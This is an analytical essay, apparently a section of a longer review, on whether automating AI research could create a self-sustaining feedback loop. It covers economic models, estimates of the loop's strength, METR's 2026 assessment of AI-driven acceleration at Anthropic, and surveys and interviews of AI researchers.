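Some researchers expect explosive economic growth but doubt that AI research would be its main cause. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett set out this view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and they attribute 0.4 percentage points of that to public and private research. About half of the growth came from firms giving each worker more capital, such as machines and buildings. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge also contributed.

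They conclude from these figures that the most valuable work to automate is whatever the economy spends the most on, and it spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, around five times their estimate of the effect of a 1 percent increase in research.

They also consider a version more favourable to research, in which research accounts for all technological progress. The effect of 1 percent more research then rises to about 0.3 percent, half the effect of 1 percent more labour. This is effectively the assumption behind β_A = 3.1, since 1/3.1 is 0.32. For general research, the innovation-network model therefore matches their result that automating a given share of research does about half as much for growth as automating the same share of production.

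However, automating a given share of research replaces much less labour than automating the same share of other work. If spending on other labour is 20 times spending on research labour, each dollar of research labour that AI replaces would contribute about ten times as much to the feedback as a dollar of other labour. Erdil and Barnett's answer is that companies will find other uses of AI more profitable, because much of the benefit of research goes to competitors and the public rather than to the company that pays for it. This is a good argument about drug discovery or materials science, but it is weaker for AI laboratories, which can use many of their own discoveries before anyone else learns of them.

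Their essay gives two reasons why AI research is no exception. A software explosion would probably run short of computing power for experiments, and research is harder to automate than it looks. According to the essay, abstract reasoning alone would let AI do only six of 14 tasks that an official American survey lists for medical scientists. Most of the others require skills such as doing laboratory work or managing a long project. They argue that AI able to do all of this could already do most other jobs.

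Medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers and faces little regulation. AI companies also know the work well, hold detailed records of how their own staff do it, and pay those staff very high salaries, so they have unusually strong reasons to automate it first.

Davidson responded to the point about computing power in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. He expects a shortage to matter mainly in the late stages of an explosion, after automated labour has multiplied research effort many times. Taking bottlenecks into account, he tentatively gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone could produce the equivalent of at least 100,000 times as much training compute in less than a year. He is not sure he disagrees with Epoch's bottom line, since a software explosion could be "unlikely" in Erdil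 and Barnett's sense and still have a probability within his range.

That reply does not address the argument about economic growth. The 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek comes closer, because it puts automated production and automated research into the same equation. In that model, growth can become explosive if AI does 13 percent of tasks everywhere. If AI does no chip research, it would have to do 39 percent of tasks everywhere else. So the model supports Erdil and Barnett's view that breadth matters, but not the idea that research would play a minor part. Research matters in the model almost entirely because of hardware research, which Erdil and Barnett's essay does not treat as a separate kind.

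### Scaling everything at once

In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tamay Besiroglu compared the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, finance and law. In the same interview, Erdil gave the example of the light bulb. The basic idea is simple, but Thomas Edison had to test many filaments before he found one that lasted, and then build power stations and lines because homes had no electricity. In their view, neither invention nor investment can get far ahead of the other.

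They expect that AI could eventually raise growth above 30 percent a year, mostly by greatly increasing the supply of labour while machines, data and technology also grow. Both founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the broad route. Patel has invested in the company.

Part of the dispute is about dates. In the interview, Erdil expected AI that could do everything a remote worker does in about 2045, and Besiroglu somewhat earlier. By then the world would have far more chips and much wider use of AI, so less of the progress would have to be explained by a software-only explosion. Patel asked how likely such an explosion would be if human-level AI arrived in 2027 instead. Besiroglu answered "quite high", because computing power could not have grown much by then, so software must have improved a great deal. By their own reasoning, evidence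 for early human-level AI is also evidence against their broad route.

Epoch AI has built GATE, a numerical model of the broad route, in which investment in computing power lets AI take over more tasks across the economy. GATE has more than 40 parameters, and under its default settings yearly growth rises by roughly 30 percentage points. The model leaves out regulation and similar obstacles to adoption, so this is an estimate of how much faster output might grow if people used AI wherever it was profitable.

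### The limits of a single family of models

Nearly all the equations in this debate descend from Jones's 1995 model, in which a shortage of researchers limits technological progress. Phil Trammell told Epoch AI that people had anchored too much on this model. He also has doubts about models such as GATE that measure automation by the fraction of tasks AI can do. He considers them qualitatively insightful but less useful than he once thought.

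Trammell's main alternative is a type of model, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in which growth depends on whether innovators can profit from their ideas before competitors replace them. If new products arrive too quickly, each one earns too little to repay its cost, and companies stop investing. In simple versions, research is a form of capital spending, so replacing researchers with AI would change nothing. Trammell calls that conclusion too extreme and says the Jones model is closer to the truth if economists have to choose one.

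β may also partly reflect competition between companies. Economists using the Jones model found that, over the past century, research effort had to grow about three times as fast as productivity, and they concluded that ideas were getting harder to find. Trammell describes recent work by James Bessen and a co-author suggesting that companies have instead spent a growing share of their research effort on displacing one another. In Trammell's example, Amazon might find it worthwhile to spend billions of dollars on logistics research to take customers from Walmart, even if those customers end up only slightly better off. In a model that leaves out this kind of competition, its effect would look like diminishing returns. Trammell is not sure that Bessen is right. If he is, the part of β_A that comes from competition could change when AI does the research.

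The Jones model could err in either direction. Like Ho and Whitfill, Trammell thinks it is too optimistic about the effect of suddenly adding many researchers. But the model penalizes parallel work partly because people communicate slowly and understand little of what their colleagues are doing. One large AI system might avoid much of that loss, in which case the model would be too pessimistic.

He also questions whether a single number can measure output. An empire whose only good was horses could keep doubling its measured consumption by doubling its herd, without ever giving its people what a middle-class American has today. So if machines made endless copies of familiar goods, real GDP could explode while living standards rose much less. New kinds of goods could have the opposite effect.

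Competition between AI companies may be the most immediate problem for the economic loop. Trammell notes that a company can spend heavily on a better language model and soon lose its customers to a rival with an even better one. The innovation-network model assumes that higher output finances more research. But if most of the benefit goes to customers as lower prices, output could rise while AI companies struggle to pay for the next generation of chips.

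## Measurements of the feedback loop in 2026

Feedback through the wider economy may take years to show up in the data, but every new model provides some evidence about the loop inside AI companies. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used such evidence for a rough calculation of the loop's strength. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

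- The return to research is r under another name: the percentage by which 1 percent more research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency.
- The response of research effort is how much more research a company gets done when its AI models improve but its people and chips stay the same.
- The response of capability is how much better a model becomes, for the same training compute, when the algorithms improve.

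They set the return to research at 1 because they assume algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Across past models, each doubling of training compute was associated with a gain of about 4.5 points. If capability is defined as the exponential of the score, its elasticity with respect to training compute is 6.5. They assume doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

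This leaves the middle term. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

To see why, suppose a company's models gain one point through better algorithms alone. Efficiency has risen by about 15 percent, and the remaining ideas are harder to find. With a return of 1, the company needs about 15 percent more research effort to keep up its old pace. If the better models supply exactly that, progress continues at a constant rate without new people or chips. If they supply more, it accelerates. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to keep up the same pace it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

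Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the actual gain per point since the arrival of coding agents. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not established that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold uplift in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the technical document published with the model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold.

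If these numbers are right, progress would slow down if the outside inputs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### How much the guesses matter

The 15 percent threshold depends on two growth rates that nobody outside the companies knows well. The table shows how the threshold changes with each rate.

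| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Growth of research inputs per year | Productivity gain needed per ECI point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 24% | no |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% | no |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% | yes |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% | no |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 11% | no |

Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold for training as a whole. If that is right and research inputs only triple, the same 9 percent puts the loop above the threshold.

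Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to "internal coding inference" (running coding models for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because such spending was probably still small next to salaries and experiments. The figure of 6.5 comes from the effect of more compute, and it may be wrong for algorithms whose gains appear mainly at large scale, like those Gundlach and colleagues studied.

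The 9 percent rests on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also expresses strong doubt about it. Even if the engineers were right, research effort would not be four times as large, because research also needs compute. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff have that weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula, quadrupling their productivity raises research effort by only about 60 percent.

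| Uplift over 16 ECI points | Strength of the loop if research effort rises equally | Strength if staff have a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 12-fold | 1.01 | 0.34 |

The top row is more realistic for most workplaces, since technical workers in a METR survey reported uplifts of 1.4- to 2-fold in early 2026. The correction for labour's share cuts the strength of the loop by two thirds in every row. This correction may be too large, because AI models can also help researchers get more out of each experiment.

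### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Better evidence came from Anthropic, whose internal data METR staff examined between August 12 and October 29, 2026, for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and figures for its spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

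METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence it saw, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

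METR estimates that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, again with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and the contributions are additive, everything else together would have made progress about 20 percent faster. METR thinks these other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Employees said AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

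One alternative explanation is that Anthropic had more money for chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But steady growth in compute, however fast, should produce steady progress, so compute growth must itself have sped up to explain a doubling of the pace. METR, which saw the figures, is confident that the growth of *training* compute did not speed up in a way that caused the acceleration. This is a good answer for training compute, but it does not cover the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments and for running AI agents, which extra revenue can also buy.

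Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, may explain another part of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three of four measures. The best fit has separate trends for reasoning models and other models, with scores for reasoning models rising roughly two to three times as fast. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, before companies had released reasoning models, so its baseline includes some of the slower trend. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

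The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR lists this as a reason it may be overestimating the acceleration, and is less sure that progress on broad, loosely defined tasks has sped up as much. But it also notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

Some of the evidence comes from models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three internal models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7-fold, and METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that the trend changed only once, with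 a jump at Claude Mythos.

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

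METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it access to their models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration. A separate agreement from October may make later findings easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now work with internal tools at Anthropic and can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

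Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, the company's evaluator, read the November assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

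### What AI does in the laboratory

If AI caused most of the acceleration, its work should be visible in the companies' records. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, whose engineers merged about eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, concludes that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done.

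A simplified calculation shows how eight times as much code can yield only about twice as much research. Suppose code has a weight of one third in a Cobb-Douglas formula for a researcher's output, and the rest of the job stays the same. Output then rises by the cube root of eight, or two. This assumes each line is as useful as before. If an AI agent writes three lines where a person would have written one, useful code has risen only 2.7-fold and output about 1.4-fold. Kwa says he assumes that code quality and length are unchanged, and that some colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

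Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work. Anthropic found no area where Claude worked fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

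Anthropic designed the index behind these figures and calculated it from its own internal messages and documents. The figures show a rapid change in how people there work, but they do not measure how much more research gets done, since AI may be leading tasks that few people would have bothered with before.

Results on the harder parts of research are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models of 2025. Recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they still have low success rates on complex debugging problems. A study of four attempts at autonomous research found weaknesses in the choice of ideas and their execution. The agents Buntz described, which failed an open-ended research assignment,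 fit the same pattern. None of these tests is large, and companies have released stronger models since.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, discusses OpenAI's records of everyday research work in a guest essay for the blog Noahpinion. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80 percent of the time averaged about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average. Based on benchmark scores, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models from that period, to reach about four hours.

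If a day's research consisted of 32 such short tasks and any failure ruined the day, a model with an 86 percent success rate would complete fewer than one day in a hundred. This estimate is too pessimistic because agents can notice and correct many of their own mistakes. Naam also acknowledges that OpenAI's research tasks and METR's benchmark tasks are not directly comparable. Still, a 16-fold gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark results as a measure of how much research AI can do alone.

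### The case for a much weaker loop

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is 1, this implies that the loop's present strength is roughly 0.1 to 0.2, far below the 0.56 that follows from the engineers' survey.

A second method that Cunningham and colleagues describe, based on spending instead of surveys, can give the same range:

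1. A company that minimises its costs spends more on the inputs that contribute more. Suppose running AI researchers takes up 10 percent of its research budget. Then 1 percent more AI labour should raise research effort by about 0.1 percent.
2. One more ECI point makes AI researchers as useful as roughly 15 to 30 percent more copies of them would be. This estimate comes from a 2023 study of how far extra computation at the time of use can replace training.
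3. One point therefore raises research effort by 1.5 to 3 percent. The loop needs 15 percent, so it is 5 to 10 times too weak.

The 10 percent share is an illustration, because nobody has published the actual figure. At a share of 50 percent, one point would raise research effort by 7.5 to 15 percent, and the loop could just about reach the threshold. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests the share can rise very quickly, at least from a low starting point.

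The method also has weaknesses that could make it underestimate the feedback loop. It assumes that companies have already adjusted their spending to what AI researchers are worth, which is doubtful when the models change every few months. The estimate in the second step comes from models that could hardly do research. A small gain in ability may be worth far more once it lets a model finish projects it would previously have abandoned.

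Naam expects AI to improve very fast and to become superhuman in fields where computers can check the answers, such as formal mathematics. He doubts that a runaway process will reach every kind of ability, which he thinks would take a major conceptual breakthrough.

### Faster progress without a self-sustaining loop

METR's doubling and a loop below the threshold are compatible. Suppose the loop has a strength of 0.5. A 1 percent improvement that comes from outside, for example from new staff, then leads to a further 0.5 percent through better AI, then 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. If staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, capabilities eventually grow twice as fast as they would without the feedback. But if the outside inputs stop growing, the later rounds get smaller and progress slows down. In general,

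speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − strength of the loop)

as long as the strength is below one and has been constant for some time. The formula makes it possible to compare the estimates.

| Estimate | Strength of the loop | Eventual speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1–0.2 | 1.1- to 1.25-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues, from the engineers' survey | 0.56 | 2.3-fold |
| METR, whole doubling due to AI | 0.5 | 2-fold |
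| METR, 80% of the doubling due to AI | 0.4 | 1.7-fold |
| METR, low and high figures, all due to AI | 0.23–0.67 | 1.3- to 3-fold |

All of these strengths are below one, so METR's finding agrees fairly well with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself. The finding is harder to reconcile with Naam's estimate, which implies that AI should have sped up progress by at most about 25 percent.

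Both could still be right if coding agents gave research a one-time boost. Suppose efficiency normally triples every year, λ and β are both one, and research effort suddenly doubles relative to its trend. Efficiency then grows twice as fast at first, but the extra effort uses up the easier ideas sooner, so growth slows to 1.4 times its pre-boost rate after six months, 1.2 times after a year, and 1.06 times after two years. From one year of faster progress, we can't tell whether the loop is strong or Anthropic is still benefiting from such a boost.

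Evidence from 2027 should help separate the two explanations. If training compute keeps growing at its present rate and the faster progress fades, the boost is the better one. If progress stays at about twice its old pace, the loop probably has a strength near 0.5. If the pace keeps rising, that would suggest the loop is getting stronger, but it would not prove the loop has passed the threshold, because Anthropic's staff and computing power would probably be growing too.

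Some evidence suggests a stronger loop. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model also said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

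Taken literally, the doubling would put the feedback loop above the threshold if the newer model were less than 4.5 ECI points ahead of Mythos 5. The limit falls to 1.5 points if staff are given a weight of only one third in research. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one worker does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

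A randomised trial would provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to measure how much a more capable model adds to productivity. A company could, for example, give its newest model to randomly chosen research teams while the others kept the previous one, and compare how much progress each group made with the same staff and chips. If the models were one ECI point apart, the threshold under Cunningham and colleagues' central assumptions would be a difference of 15 percent. A difference that small would be hard to detect with only a few teams, so a company would do better to compare models several points apart.

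## What AI researchers say about the feedback loop

No company seems to have published a trial of this kind, so economists still have to learn about the loop partly from what researchers tell them. Since 2016, several groups have asked researchers about it, in surveys of published authors and in long interviews with a few dozen people. Most of those interviewed expect AI to speed up AI research, but they disagree far more about whether this would lead to further speed-ups.

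### Three surveys of published authors

The largest survey dates from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues during the previous year. Grace had run very similar surveys in 2016 and 2022, so answers can be compared over seven years.

In one question, the researchers asked respondents to suppose that AI systems do nearly all research and development. The argument was that improvements in AI would then speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that within less than five years this feedback loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of ...". Respondents chose one of five bands to rate how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

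They also asked two questions about the years after human-level AI, which they defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Explosive technological progress 2 years after human-level AI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
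| The same after 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after human-level AI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| The same after 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

Grace and colleagues point out that in all three years a majority rated the argument about even, likely or quite likely. At least half also rated it about even or lower, because the median is in the middle band. In their summary, the median respondent did not expect an explosion but took the possibility seriously.

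The first question is about whether a tenfold acceleration could follow if AI did nearly all research, so an answer of 50 percent does not imply a 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion. AI may never do nearly all research, and the acceleration might not follow even if it did. The claim is stronger than the one in most economic models in one respect, because it covers all technology.

The low figures for the first two years also need careful reading, because the two years begin only when machines can do everything, including surgery and wiring a house. In the economists' models, the feedback loop starts once AI can do AI research, which may happen much earlier. Someone who expected technological progress to speed up before machines mastered physical work could reasonably have given a low probability to a further jump afterwards.

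Few respondents seem to have thought that way in 2023. They expected AI researcher to be the last of four occupations to become automatable, after truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics. They gave AI a 50% chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system has since written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops have lower standards than the main conferences.

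Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade if only half as much of a given input had been available. Respondents thought a slower fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, and less research effort or slower progress in algorithms the least. This fits the view that computing power limits what extra researchers can achieve. But the estimates are rough, and so many were 0 or 100 percent that Grace and colleagues suspect some respondents misunderstood the question.

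These results are now mostly out of date. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version in October 2025, but the answers date from 2022 and 2023, before reasoning models and coding agents. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, does not seem to have published a later one.

### Which work would go first

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, non-profits and universities how they spend their time and which parts of their jobs AI might take over.

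All eight researchers expected engineering tasks, such as writing and debugging code, to drive automation over the next five years. They considered forming hypotheses and planning projects just as important, but said these took much less time. In the task models, these two tasks could become weak links once AI takes over the engineering.

The eight disagreed about the pace. Two thought that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, and that this might cover half or more of their own work. Four expected assistants to keep improving but to automate few tasks completely. The other two expected only a modest effect on research. One participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper limit. Two years later, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading companies, so the two optimists were more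 accurate about engineering.

Owen also showed participants two sample tasks. In one, an AI system would replace a component of a language model with a more efficient variant, retrain the model briefly and measure the result. Six of the eight thought AI that could do such tasks on its own would automate a substantial part of their working hours. But one estimated the saving at 60 percent of the job and another at "hours or days in a multi-month project". If nothing else about the job changed, the first researcher would finish projects 2.5 times as fast, while the second would finish only slightly sooner. They disagreed about how AI researchers spend their time, and a better forecast of AI capabilities would not have settled that.

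Several participants doubted that AI agents would be reliable enough. One described asking an agent to implement a method from a paper and test it. If the agent reports that the method failed, the researcher cannot tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake, and may have to repeat the work. Others thought AI systems would struggle with open-ended goals, such as raising a model's score from 75 to 80 percent by whatever means they could find.

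### Nine hundred times the labour

In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies about what automation would do, rather than when it would happen. Forethought published the results in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025).

They asked the five to imagine that each employee at their company was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much cognitive labour. Its computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate, and it would have enough extra chips to run the copies.

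The interviewers first asked each researcher to describe a past project that had taken at least a month and to estimate how much faster it would have gone in this company. They then asked how soon the company would make the overall AI progress that would otherwise take three, ten or thirty years.

Their estimates ranged from 2 to 20 times the normal pace, and they stressed how uncertain they were. Ten years of progress would take five years at the low end and six months at the high end. Even 20 is much less than 900, and most of the researchers gave the same reason: experiments take time to run on a limited number of chips. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power.

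The five disagreed about how much the copies could achieve with the same chips. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so copies that were better at picking them could make a large difference. A third counted confused research questions as a kind of bug, and thought the company would save a great deal of computing power if nobody ever ran an experiment and then realised that the question had been misguided.

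The researchers expected the largest gains in small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. Large runs would benefit less, because engineers usually remove bugs at small scale first. Small experiments can also mislead. One researcher gave the example of training language models on human feedback, which helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not help the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2. A team that tested the method only on the small models could have dropped it.

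Researchers also suggested a few benefits of the copies beyond faster experiments. The copies could produce text for training the next model, which could then produce better text. They might also coordinate better than human employees, whose managers often lack information or pursue their own goals. One researcher thought the company should use many of its copies to earn money for more chips. Another pointed out that robotics and fusion research depend on data from the physical world, which arrives slowly no matter how many copies the company runs.

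The estimates of 2 to 20 are among the few answers from practitioners that economists can turn into a model parameter. They do not show whether progress would keep accelerating, because the scenario contains a single, very large increase in labour and does not specify how much the workforce grows or improves as its discoveries accumulate.

### Twenty-five interviews and a common misreading

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, asking about the feedback loop itself. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five were at other firms or non-profits.

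Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason was that it would speed up every other danger, and 17 feared that institutions would be too slow to adapt. But considering a risk severe doesn't imply considering it likely. Technical doubts about explosive growth appear in 16 of the 25 interviews, so at least 11 of the 20 who named the risk also expressed such doubts.

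Field and colleagues write that all but two of their 25 participants were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion, or at least speculating about one, "as if it were the natural consequence of automating AI research". The two exceptions disliked the term. The other 23 were willing to talk through the scenario, but this does not mean they all predict an explosion. They differed widely over when it might happen and how fast it would go, and the interviewer did not ask anyone for a probability.

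Two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. A large group thought it was possible, which is a much weaker view than expecting it to happen.

The definition participants heard adds to the difficulty. Field and colleagues described an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". In a growth model, exponential growth means that the growth rate is constant, neither rising nor falling. A participant who focused on the word "exponential" might have agreed only that progress would continue much as it has recently. In one question, Field and colleagues instead referred to "explosive growth" beyond human comprehension, which is closer to what economists mean by an intelligence explosion.

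Field (2026) later described the disagreement more precisely in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*. He writes that the participants accepted that AI can help improve AI but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound into a runaway process. Twelve of the 21 who addressed the point expected existing trends to continue until AI systems could do the work of human AI researchers, while the other nine saw larger obstacles on the way. An economist would find it more useful to know how many expected both automation and a runaway process afterwards, but Field does not give that number.

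The participants also disagreed about whether outsiders would see the loop at work. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on the government. Those who expected secrecy argued that computing power would be worth more in research than in serving customers. One guessed that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. A start-up founder argued instead that AI companies have to raise some $20 billion a year and need growing revenue to persuade investors. If the founder is right, companies will have to keep dividing their chips between customers and automated research.

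### Reasons for and against

Researchers who expect full automation often start from the trend in task lengths. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that the longest tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every four months, and that perhaps five more doublings would bring them to 40 hours. At that rate, AI systems would handle a working week of research about 20 months after the interview. The trend doesn't show whether progress will accelerate, but researchers who expect acceleration can use it to estimate when.

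A professor instead saw much of AI research as one enormous search for the settings that work best, such as a model's size or the way it learns. The professor thought AI could carry out this search with enough computing power, and could think of no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

The same company researcher thought the decisive step was for models to judge their own answers. Until they can do this well enough, people have to check the results, and their time limits how fast the work can go.

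Judging ideas is harder, and many of the doubts are about it. In 15 of the 25 interviews, participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that producing ideas would be easy and that the main difficulty would be telling good ones from bad. A PhD student explained that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Even experienced people struggle to recognise those few in advance, so a model would have little data to learn from.

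That student still expected AI systems to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within one or two years. Whether such ordinary improvements can sustain a feedback loop without rare, fundamental ideas depends on how much each contributed to past progress.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks rare, radically new ideas matter less than people suppose. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), he describes most of the field's progress as routine work in which researchers make a working system larger, see what breaks, and fix it. He doubts that AI can invent radically new ideas yet, but expects that it could improve itself without them, only more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues' study of algorithmic progress is only partly evidence against this view. It traces most of the measured gains to the transformer, which was a new idea, and to a better balance between model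 size and data, which researchers found by training many models and comparing the results. Clark expects AI to do that second kind of work.

Participants raised shortages of computing power in 11 of the interviews and shortages of data in five. Some saw the shortage of computing power as an engineering problem that larger data centres would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Field and colleagues do not list diminishing returns among the main constraints that participants raised. This is notable because β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, decides the outcome in the simplest economic models. Researchers may rarely think about diminishing returns because they see how hard the next improvement is, but not how the difficulty changes over decades.

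One company researcher said that AI already contributes to AI research and that its share of the work will grow gradually. The researcher thought people wrongly imagine that nobody is doing recursive self-improvement today and that somebody will one day switch it on. The economic models also allow for gradual change, since a loop can pass the threshold without any visible break.

### Companies and universities

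Field and colleagues found that researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a fairly direct path to automated AI research. Academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough, and they were more doubtful about explosive growth.

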